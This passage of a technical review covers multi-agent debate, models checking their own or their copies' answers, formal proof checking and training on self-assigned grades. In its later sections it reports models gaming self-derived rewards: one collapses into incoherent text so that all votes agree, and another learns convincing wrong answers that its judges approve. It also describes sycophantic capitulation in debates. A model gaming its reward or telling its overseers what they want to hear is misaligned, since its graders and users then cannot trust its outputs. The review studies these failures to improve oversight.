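Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, kept the same belief model but let each copy state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. More confident answers then carry more weight. They prove that the expected belief in the correct answer rises if confident answers are more often correct than hesitant ones.

In the example with three copies, suppose that correct answers add a weight of 1.5 and wrong answers add 0.5. The expected belief then rises from 60% to 67.8% in one round. But if the copies are more confident when they are wrong, so that the two weights swap, it falls to 51.9%. This could happen when the copies share a false belief.

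Zhu and colleagues also varied the starting answers by drawing ten and selecting five that included as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for a Qwen model and from 74% to 90% for a Llama model. The selection improves the starting point of the debate, but the belief still follows a martingale from there.

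The proof that variety helps assumes that a debate with more distinct starting answers is at least as likely to end with the correct answer, which is most of what it is meant to establish. Selecting for variety can also discard useful information. If eight of ten answers agree and two differ, selecting for variety increases the influence of the two. In ordinary debates, the correlation between variety and improvement was positive but tiny, at 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

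With both changes, debate beat the plain vote in all 16 combinations of model and test, typically by about two percentage points. The copies first needed reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to state their confidence accurately and to use each other's. Training them only to combine answers, with no reward for accurate confidence, gave worse results in 15 of the 16 combinations. This is good evidence that confidence can help, but it does not show that untrained copies would benefit from stating it.

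In 2025, Hu and colleagues published a theorem in favour of debate that rests on different assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. In the theorem, each response is evidence about a hidden "concept", such as the right way to understand the problem. A copy multiplies the evidence from all the responses, so one strong argument can outweigh several weak ones.

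Suppose one response favours the correct concept by 4 to 1, and two others favour a wrong one by 1.5 to 1 each. Together, they favour the correct concept by 4 to 2.25, so the one response outweighs the other two. If all three were equally strong evidence, the majority would win.

The theorem requires at least one copy to start with a response that fits the correct concept better than any other. It also assumes that, once the concept is fixed, a copy's next response no longer depends on the question or the earlier discussion. Under these and some milder conditions, debate is more likely to be right than a vote on the first answers.

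Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theorems are compatible because they describe different situations. Debate is neutral when the copies are symmetric and helps when at least one has a correct and informative response. The theorem in favour of debate does not apply when every copy starts with the same mistake, because there is no correct response to amplify.

Yoa and colleagues propose a method in which one model acts as leader and answers alone. It consults another model only if the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer show that it is uncertain. This avoids most of the computation that debate requires, but the method is limited because the leader's confident errors never trigger a discussion.

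### Ten copies against two controls

A debate gives a copy another attempt, more text in its context and other answers to read. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used two controls in *The Cost of Consensus* to isolate the effect of the other answers. For each of three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters), they ran teams of ten copies for three rounds. In the debates, each copy read a shortened version of the other nine copies' reasoning.

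In the first control, each copy revised its answer without seeing any other answers. In the second, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended in a vote among the ten copies. The questions were math problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and multiple-choice questions from difficult subjects such as college physics (MMLU-Hard).

| Model and test | Single answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction |
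|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction was more accurate than debate in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, even reasoning about unrelated problems was more useful than reasoning about the actual problem. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly because every copy read the others' reasoning. The comparison doesn't include a plain vote on the ten first answers, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement over a single answer came from revising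 rather than voting.

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how often a copy gave the answer that had been most common in the previous round. The highest rate was 85.5%, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. Letting each copy read only two others instead of nine lowered this rate to 77.2%. The measure doesn't account for whether the majority was right, so a high rate doesn't by itself mean the copies made bad decisions.

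They also compared the vote with the share of problems that at least one copy had solved. The gap was largest for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where 53.0% of the problems were solved by at least one copy but the vote was right on only 20.7%, a difference of 32.3 percentage points. No vote could close this gap completely, since a single copy may be right by luck.

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's own figures, this gap was largest where copies adopted the majority answer least often (26.5% of the time). This contradicts their claim that adopting the majority answer is the strongest predictor of the gap. In that case, Ministral's copies abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading the others' reasoning, yet they agreed with one another less than they did under self-correction. Reading so much reasoning seems to have confused them rather than made them conform.

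On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's copies corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers in the debate and dropped only 12.9% of their correct ones, but the team still did worse than with self-correction. This is probably because, as with revision in general, there were more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. If about 60 of 100 answers are correct at the start, these rates fix 7.6 wrong answers and spoil 7.7 correct ones, so the debate barely changes the score.

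These results don't settle the question for the strongest models of late 2026, which may be much better at judging an argument. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested committees of GPT-5.6 models, some of them made up of copies, and committees that included two open models. The committees discussed 50 questions about political and social issues, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

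The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, depending on the committee, but in only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Even with hostile instructions, two copies debating each other expressed mild disagreement in just 12% of replies, compared with 44% for models from different families.

The copies rarely changed their answers. In debates between two copies, speakers changed their chosen option in only 4.1% of turns. Across all the committees, at least 92% of final choices matched the initial ones. An orchestrator therefore shouldn't take a heated exchange as evidence that the copies have reconsidered. These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether discussion makes such models more accurate.

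### Following a majority, a speaker or an argument

A copy may change its answer because most of the others gave a different one (*conformity*) or because another speaker seems confident or important (*deference*). It may also change its answer because it read an argument that exposes a real mistake, as a good checker should.

Conformity can also be reasonable, since several independent answers are good evidence. But at the error correlation of 0.64 from the example where a tenth of the tasks are hard, five copies count as only 1.4 independent votes, so a copy that treats four agreeing copies as four independent answers gives them too much weight.

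Bertalanič and Fortuna found signs of deference as well as conformity. In their debates, the copies saw the other answers listed in order of stated confidence, and they tended to favour the first answer as well as follow the majority. The order and the confidence always changed together, so either could explain the preference for the first answer. Brown and colleagues found a clearer case of deference to status in judges that gave up correct verdicts because of a note about an expert.

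In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) use the term *sycophancy* for agreement in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its task. They counted how many debates that began with a disagreement, and with at least one participant right, failed to end with everyone giving the correct answer.

With two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, 86% of such debates on common-sense questions failed, and with two copies of Qwen3 32B, 82% did. If the copies had settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, half would have failed. The failures include debates in which the copies continued to disagree, as well as those in which they agreed on the wrong answer.

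Adding a third copy lowered the failure rates to 49% and 43%. Part of this improvement may come from easier starting points, because two of three copies can already be right when the debate begins.

Yao and colleagues had another model rate how sycophantic each debater was. These ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with how often debaters abandoned correct answers. But the rater saw the debaters change their answers, so the two measures overlap. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that sycophancy caused the changes.

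They also told each debater to be either a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees or a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony. Debates among peacemakers had the worst results, and mixing the two roles often gave the best. For two copies of Qwen, however, the roles made little difference to accuracy on common-sense questions, which ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%. A single copy scored 85.5% without any debate.

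Having a judge choose between the two debaters' answers helped more. With two copies of Qwen as debaters and a third as judge, accuracy rose to 86.7% on the common-sense questions. On a harder test of general knowledge, accuracy reached 71.1%, compared with 66.5% for a single copy.

### Hiding who said what

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested whether copies react to the source of an answer. Each of five copies saw its own previous answer and one other copy's. When the two answers differed, the researchers recorded how often a copy switched to the other answer and how often it kept its own.

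With identical copies, chance determines which copy gave which answer. A copy that judged only the content should therefore switch to the other copy's answer about as often as it keeps its own. When the answers were labelled by author, Qwen2.5 32B switched to the other copy's answer to medical questions 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without the labels, it switched 51.2% of the time and kept its own 48.8% of the time.

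Comparing the two conditions shows that the labels alone made copies favour the other answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, and their own answer in the remaining two.

This may seem to conflict with self-attribution bias, in which models rate their own outputs too leniently, but the difference may come from the task. Asking a model to rate an answer encourages it to defend that answer, while debate instructions usually tell it to revise its answer with the help of others.

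Removing the labels made the copies' revisions more useful. On the medical questions, it reduced the rate at which Qwen2.5 32B switched from a correct answer to a wrong one by 64%, but the rate at which it switched from a wrong answer to a correct one by only 15%. An orchestrator can remove the labels simply by passing answers on without saying which copy wrote them. This doesn't eliminate conformity, though, because a copy can still see which answer is most common.

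### Agreement before and after discussion

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared groups of copies with 100 groups of people who had discussed the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that shows four cards and asks which ones to turn over to test a rule. Each copy represented one person and started with that person's pre-discussion answer as its belief. All the copies ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, in either chat or reasoning mode.

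Of the 45 human groups in which every person spoke, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% for groups of copies in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. The copies started from people's initial answers, which are often wrong on this puzzle, so they began with mistakes they might not have made themselves.

Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, so that the copies couldn't rely on a memorized solution to the famous puzzle. In reasoning mode, 98.7% of the groups still agreed, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer, up from 12.0% with the familiar version.

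To see what the discussion contributed, Shao also ran groups in which the copies couldn't read one another's messages. The table gives the results for the familiar version of the puzzle.

| Mode and condition | All agree, correct | All agree, wrong | Unanimous answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, messages hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% | 85% |
| Chat, messages visible | 55.0% | 32.0% | 63% |
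| Reasoning, messages hidden | 91.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reasoning, messages visible | 88.3% | 11.7% | 88% |

In chat mode, discussion doubled the number of groups that agreed on the correct answer but increased the number that agreed on a wrong answer sevenfold. A unanimous answer was therefore much less reliable after discussion. An orchestrator that uses agreement as evidence should record the copies' answers before they read one another's.

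Copies that keep adopting the majority answer can also return to a wrong consensus after some of them have been corrected. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) models this with 16 shared records, 14 of them wrong, that are updated by majority. Nine checks of randomly chosen records are enough on average to put the right answer in the majority, even though some checks fall on records that are already right. A 95% chance of lasting recovery takes 23 checks, mainly because the majority updates that follow are partly random and can bring the wrong answer back. Checking each of the 16 records once against a reliable source would correct them all.

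## Checks that bring in evidence from outside the model

Copies of a model have the same knowledge from training, but a checker can still get information that the worker didn't have. It can open a file the worker never read, or run the worker's code and find that it crashes. Even without new data, it can compare the worker's answer with another attempt, or answer a narrower question than the worker had to.

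These methods differ in how much they depend on the shared weights. A second attempt often contains the same error as the first. Asking a narrower question also relies on the model, but the model may be able to answer it correctly. The contents of a file and the output of a program don't depend on the model's judgment, although the model still chooses what to look at and interprets the result.

Evidence from outside the model helps by lowering *s* in the earlier formula *q*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the chance that worker and checker share the cause of a failure. If *q* is 90%, lowering *s* from 50% to 10% raises the share of errors caught from 45% to 81%.

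### A second look that repeats the error

Having a model look at the same evidence again may add very little. The six models in *Verification Mirage* answered questions about medical images from five datasets, and each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers and about 81% of the correct ones, so a correct answer was only 1.15 times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one.

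The models' tendency to accept their own errors, described earlier, was strong. When models judged a combined set of 20,394 wrong answers without being told who wrote them, the adjusted odds that a model accepted an answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high if the answer was its own. At these ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

One possible reason is that seeing the proposed answer sways the checker. To test this, the researchers had the models answer the questions again without seeing their first, wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. By a separate count, only 125 of 1,503 wrong answers (8.3%) became correct. Hiding the answer didn't stop the models from misreading the image in the same way.

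Another possibility is that the checker pays too little attention to the image. When the researchers replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset, the models still accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 80% of the correct ones. Cropping the image to the relevant region made the models accept fewer answers of both kinds, but did not clearly help them tell the two apart.

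Some of the approvals gave almost no evidence that the answer was correct. In 68 cases where Phi-4-Multimodal had approved a "yes" or a "no", the researchers asked it about the opposite answer, and it approved that too in 63.

### Turning an answer into a narrower question

The study also proposes a repair, MirageCheck, that rechecks only the answers a model has accepted. It uses copies of that same model in three steps:

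1. **Contrast:** The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. An instance that can't see the image then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image.
2. **Measure:** A fresh instance looks at the image and answers only that question, without seeing either of the two answers.
3. **Bind:** Another instance reads this observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The approval stands only if it picks the original one.

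Suppose the first answer is that a chest X-ray shows fluid beside the lung, and the second is that it shows air. Fluid looks white on an X-ray and air looks black, so the neutral question could be whether the area is light or dark. A model that can't make the diagnosis reliably may still see the difference in brightness. The second answer is there to identify a detail worth checking. It may itself be wrong, and it doesn't count as a vote against the first.

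On average, MirageCheck lowered the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.0% to 44.8%, though another table in the paper gives 39.5%. It also lowered the share of correct answers accepted, from about 81% to 64%. The researchers compared it with simpler rules on one of the datasets to find out whether it did more than make the checker stricter. The likelihood ratios here are calculated from their error rates.

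| Check | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Likelihood ratio of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 85.2% | 72.5% | 1.18 |
| Self-check, with some approvals withdrawn at random | 76.9% | 66.3% | 1.16 |
| Self-check, with approval withdrawn if a second attempt disagrees | 81.3% | 64.9% | 1.25 |
| MirageCheck | 68.6% | 40.3% | 1.70 |

MirageCheck was the most informative of the four, but passing it was still weak evidence that an answer was correct. It also needed about nine requests to the model per answer. A majority vote among ordinary self-checks that used nine requests was less effective, accepting 76% of wrong answers in a test on two datasets, compared with 56% for MirageCheck, counting only the 46% of cases in which all the methods compared gave a verdict.

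When the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, ordinary self-checks lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%. MirageCheck prevented this drop but left accuracy almost unchanged, at 41.3%.

All six models are small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they had trouble using the evidence they received. In one experiment, five of them judged whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 44% when given a true but irrelevant coordinate, and only 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question. Larger models would probably make better use of such evidence, so the 71.0% figure is a poor guide to how often larger models accept their own errors.

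### What ten attempts agree on

An agent that does office work or writes code usually has more evidence to consult than a single image. The VeriHarness study by Zhang and colleagues used five benchmarks in which agents produced reports, spreadsheets or code from a folder of files. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each made ten attempts at every task, then checked their own attempts without access to the correct answers.

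To test how reliably agreement between copies indicates a correct answer, the researchers examined Opus's ten attempts at each of 434 tasks in banking, law and consulting. The grading criteria listed 1,692 points that the answers should cover, such as a figure or a legal conclusion. All ten attempts agreed on 917 of these points, but they were wrong on 34% of those. Some of these errors are probably omissions, because the researchers also counted it as agreement when all ten attempts left a point out.

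The attempts disagreed on the other 775 points. The most common value was right on only 47% of these, but at least one attempt was right on 74%. Perfect selection among the attempts could therefore do much better than a vote on these points, but it couldn't correct errors where every attempt gave the same wrong value.

### Resolving disagreements and challenging agreement

VeriHarness gives these two problems to separate instances of the model. The *disagreement resolver* looks for evidence to decide between competing values, while the *consensus challenger* tries to refute what all the attempts agree on. A third instance, the *adjudicator*, reads both sets of findings in a fresh context.

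In the paper's example, the task is to find a company's 2025 revenue in its final financial report. Two attempts give 100 million dollars, citing a draft of the report, and a third gives 120 million dollars, citing the final version. The resolver checks the version history, confirms that the final report replaced the draft, and settles on 120 million. The challenger checks the currency, which nobody has disputed, and finds from the source file that it is euros. The adjudicator combines the two findings and has the answer changed to 120 million euros.

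A majority vote would have returned 100 million dollars. Even the best of the three attempts had the wrong currency, so this case needed both outside evidence and a revision.

The resolver tries to pick the check that will reduce its uncertainty the most. *Entropy* measures uncertainty about which value is correct. If *b*(*v*) is the resolver's estimate of the probability that value *v* is correct, then:

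*H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(*v*) log₂ *b*(*v*)

expected gain of a check = *H*(*b*) − average *H*(*b*) after seeing the result

If the resolver considers 100 million and 120 million equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. Confirming that each figure appears in its source report leaves the entropy unchanged, because both figures do appear. Finding out which report is final removes the full bit, because it settles the question. In practice, the model roughly estimates which check would be most useful without calculating these quantities.

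The challenger has no competing value to guide it, so it has to search for ways the shared answer could be wrong. It recalculates figures from the raw data, checks the attempts' interpretation of the task against the source files, and looks for requirements that every attempt missed. The adjudicator can uphold a finding, overturn it or leave it open. It then chooses an attempt to start from and lists the changes the evidence supports.

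The table gives the average scores over the five benchmarks. The researchers also tested a simpler checker that had the same model, files and tools as VeriHarness but no separate roles and no library of advice.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Choice by the simpler checker | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Choice by VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
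| Choice and revision by the simpler checker | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| Choice and revision by VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice among the ten attempts | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The full procedure improved on a single attempt by 6.2 points for Gemini and 6.4 for Claude (before rounding). The same tools without the procedure gave a little over half of this gain. Both models still scored well below what they would have achieved by always choosing the best of their existing attempts.

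Much of the procedure's advantage over the simpler checker came from 18 short guides that people wrote on how particular kinds of document go wrong and how to check them. Some of the guides included scripts. Without the guides, the full procedure scored 51.3 with Gemini and 53.8 with Claude, only 0.6 and 0.7 points above the simpler checker with revision. Dividing the work among instances therefore adds little unless they also have guidance on what to look for.

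The model could also write such guides itself if it had outside feedback. In another experiment, Claude read its failures on practice tasks along with the grader's verdicts, then wrote new guides. On new tasks, the guides it wrote from scratch raised scores by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another, and worked better than the human-written ones.

### Shared errors that survive the search

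VeriHarness improved results mainly where the answers differed. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, its choice scored 6.1 points above Claude's average attempt when the ten answers differed, but only 0.6 points above when they all matched. A checker can't improve the result much by choosing among matching answers, so it has to correct them.

On these tasks, the challenger never refuted a point that all ten attempts had right, but it missed many errors. It tended to stop checking where the attempts had stopped. In about 70% of the shared errors it failed to correct, it had checked an intermediate result that was correct, while the error was in a later step.

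An orchestrator with a single patch has no disagreements to resolve unless it pays for more attempts, but it can still use the challenger's approach. Claude's average rose from 49.6 to 52.6 with the challenger alone and to 54.3 with the resolver alone, though both gains include the benefit of choosing among ten attempts. With Claude, choosing an attempt using the full procedure cost $3.92 per task, and revising it cost about three times as much. Neither figure includes the cost of the ten attempts.

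### Proofs that software can check

In mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof, so the verdict doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The most popular tool for this among mathematicians is Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the *kernel* accepts it. A model and all its copies may approve a proof because they believe the same false intermediate result, but the kernel will reject the proof unless it contains a valid derivation of that result.

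In October 2026, OpenAI published both checked and unchecked mathematical proofs from an unreleased model and announced the results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

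According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. This alone is weak evidence that formal checking prevents errors. A single mistake caused all three withdrawals, and it could easily have occurred in a manuscript without code by chance, since more than half had none. The better reason to trust a checked proof is that Lean's kernel would have rejected an invalid step.

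Three withdrawals in one day also don't show how many of the unchecked manuscripts contain errors. In its notes on the release, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that some of the results without a formal version "could have issues".

### What a checked proof leaves open

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement is the one the author intended. Xena gives a short example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean code states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3:

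*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

This statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

Nobody could prove this version, which would expose the mistake. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a theorem is meant to cover all even numbers with some property, but a slip in the code restricts it to numbers that are both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so the theorem is trivially true, and the kernel will accept a proof of it.

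Code can also prove a real result but not the paper's main claim. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main result.

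Checking the statement usually takes much less work than checking the proof, but the definitions behind it can be long. In November 2026, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. A person or a model has to compare this code with the intended mathematics. If a copy of the model that wrote the statement does this, it may share that model's misunderstandings, so shared errors remain a problem, though a smaller one.

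Someone also has to be able to run the check. Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code and asked a mathematician to examine it. An ordinary machine ran out of memory, and the mathematician could run the check only after Anthropic provided access to a computer with 96 processor cores.

The kernel can also have bugs. Lean's developers published reports on kernel bugs twice in August 2026. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a common precaution is to recheck the proof with several independently written kernels, in the hope that they don't share the same bug. This is the idea behind N-version programming, and it works less well if the kernels' authors made similar mistakes.

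A stronger precaution is to prove that the kernel is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude models wrote under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so trust in con-leche doesn't depend on the models' opinion of their work. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and it doesn't rule out bugs in the software that turns the kernel's code into a running program. Mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

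### Tests that the worker wrote

Running a program also produces evidence that doesn't depend on the model's beliefs. A test shows only that the program gave the expected output for one input, whereas a proof can cover every input. Someone also has to decide what the expected output should be, just as someone has to choose the formal statement to prove.

If the worker writes its own tests, it may build its misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. In the missile experiment by Ron and colleagues, a worker that measured the wrong circle could also have written a test that expected that circle's size. The program would then pass, and rerunning the test would give the same result.

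Such tests can still catch slips, such as a crash or a missing minus sign. Suppose 70 of 100 patches are correct, 15 contain a slip and 15 rest on a misunderstanding of the task. The worker's tests catch 12 of the slips but only one of the misunderstandings. Of the 87 patches that pass, 70 are correct, so the share of correct patches rises from 70% to about 80%. But misunderstandings now make up 14 of the 17 remaining errors, up from half. These are the errors a copy is most likely to share, so its approval adds less evidence after the tests have passed than before.

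A checker can run the tests on the code from before the repair to see whether they detect the reported bug. A test that passes both before and after the repair does not detect it. The checker can also deliberately break the patch and rerun the tests to see whether they would detect a mistake. Neither method reveals a wrong expected value. For that, the checker needs a source other than the worker, such as the user's bug report, a published specification or an existing program known to be correct.

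A fresh copy that writes new tests from the user's request can't copy the worker's expected values, but it may arrive at the same wrong values on its own. On both benchmarks in the VeriHarness experiment, the guides that Claude developed warn the checker not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matches the existing attempts.

Sometimes no source settles what the output should be. The missile specification, for instance, defines an angle ambiguously, so two careful testers could expect different results from the same input. Running the program can show which reading it follows, but only the person who wrote the specification can say which one is correct.

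## Training a model on grades given by its own copies

A developer can also use the copies' verdicts to train the model. The model produces several answers to a problem, its copies grade them or vote, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly graded answers more likely. The updated model then answers the next batch of problems and grades those answers. Reinforcement learning, the usual method, makes an answer more likely if its grade is above the average for that problem and less likely if it is below.

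In an early example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of such training with Llama 2 70B. The model got better at following instructions and at grading, and it outscored a 2023 version of GPT-4 on a leaderboard where another language model judges the answers. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), such methods performed poorly in mathematics.

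### How training exploits grading errors

When a checker wrongly approves a patch in an ordinary review, one bad patch gets through, but the same mistake in training makes the model more likely to give similar wrong answers later.

Suppose that out of 100 answers, 40 are correct, 50 are obviously wrong and 10 are wrong but convincing. The copies approve the correct and the convincing ones, so they are six times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 6). If training eliminates the rejected answers and keeps the others in proportion, 80% of the new answers will be correct, double the original share. But the copies will approve all of the new answers, so the ratio will fall to 1 and an approval will no longer help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

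Accuracy may not rise if convincing errors are easier to learn than correct answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about school mathematics problems and measured their accuracy with a hidden answer key. The answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Over three runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the model approved an average of 72% of answers before training and 94% after, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the approval rate did not become inflated.

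Other models also approved more of the wrong answers after this training. The table gives results from one of the three runs, with likelihood ratios calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Likelihood ratio, before | Likelihood ratio, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 1.48 | 1.07 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 1.66 | 1.22 |
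| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 1.56 | 1.14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 1.27 | 1.06 |
| Unanimous panel from three model families | 44% | 55% | 1.71 | 1.16 |

The damage was smaller when the models could reason. In the notation used earlier:

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*F* − *a*(1 − *T*)

The approval rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − *a*, the share of wrong answers. With reasoning, accuracy was 76–88% before training, and after training the approval rate exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. The remaining errors were still hard to catch, and in one test with reasoning the judge approved 54% of them.

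Zhou lowered the false acceptance rate from 72% to 1% by having the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review. The rate stayed at zero when these verdicts served as the training reward. A judge that answers independently and approves only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The judge could solve most of the problems the worker had failed, probably because only the worker's reasoning had been suppressed. A copy working under the same conditions would repeat many more of the worker's errors.

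### Sharpening

Grades from a model's own copies give it no new information, so any improvement must come from better use of what it already knows. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this *sharpening* in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Training makes the model more likely to give the responses it rates highest, and a fully sharpened model always gives its top-rated response.

The theorems use a simple rating, the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole response. The most probable response can be hard to find because the model writes word by word. Suppose 60% of responses start with "A" and split evenly among three continuations, while the other 40% are all the same response, which starts with "B". The "B" response is the most probable, since each "A" response has a probability of only 20%. But a model that always picks the most likely next word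 starts with "A", so it never produces the "B" response.

One way to sharpen a model is to sample many responses to each task, keep the top-rated one and train on it. Another is reinforcement learning with the rating as the reward and a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of the second method is:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

If β is 1 and three responses have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the new probabilities are 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. A smaller β shifts even more probability to the most likely response.

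Sharpening raises accuracy only if the model's top-rated response is correct more often than its usual response. The theorems guarantee that the model will be sharpened, but not that this condition holds. In experiments with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses was often more accurate than always picking the most likely next word.

The original model must also produce the top-rated response often enough for training to find it. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this with a *coverage coefficient*:

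*C* = E[1 / P(top-rated response)]

If the top-rated response has a probability of 1% on every task, *C* is 100, and the model needs 100 attempts on average to produce it once. Training needs a number of samples roughly proportional to *C*, although reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses sometimes needs fewer.

Sharpening can also leave accuracy unchanged while making errors harder to detect. In the earlier example with the hard tenth of tasks, a large majority vote is wrong about as often as a single run. If training makes every run give the majority's answer, the error rate stays at 10%. But the copies now always agree, so checking for disagreement no longer reveals errors.

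### Rewarding the majority answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used a majority vote as the reward in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answered each problem 32 times, and each answer earned 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

This worked well at first. The model's accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked at about twice its level before training. With two of the three training sets, the peak was about as high as with true labels. With the third, which had 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps. Shafayat and colleagues put that peak at 75% of what training with true labels achieved.

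Accuracy then collapsed on the third set while the reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1. This earned the full reward because all 32 answers agreed.

Three changes helped. With labels for only 1% of the problems, the researchers could tell when to stop training. Taking the votes from the original model instead of the model being trained kept training stable. Training on only the easiest third of the problems avoided collapse for three full passes. The researchers could select these problems without labels, by how strongly the votes agreed.

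Other rewards a model derives from its own outputs also fail eventually, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. They compared majority voting with four measures of the model's confidence. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty about each word led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings they tried, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

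The number of training problems made a large difference. With 600 steps in every case, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, but training on 512 or more always led to collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. In a simplified model, the tendency to give a certain answer to problem *i* has two parts:

tendency = *u*ᵢ + λ*v*

Here *u*ᵢ is specific to the problem, *v* is a preference shared by all problems, such as a liking for a certain number, and λ is the strength of the shared preference. With *N* problems, each *u*ᵢ receives only 1/*N* of the training, but every problem contributes to *v*. More problems therefore give the shared preference more time to grow before the individual answers settle. Collapse begins at roughly this number of problems:

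*N*_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²*G*)

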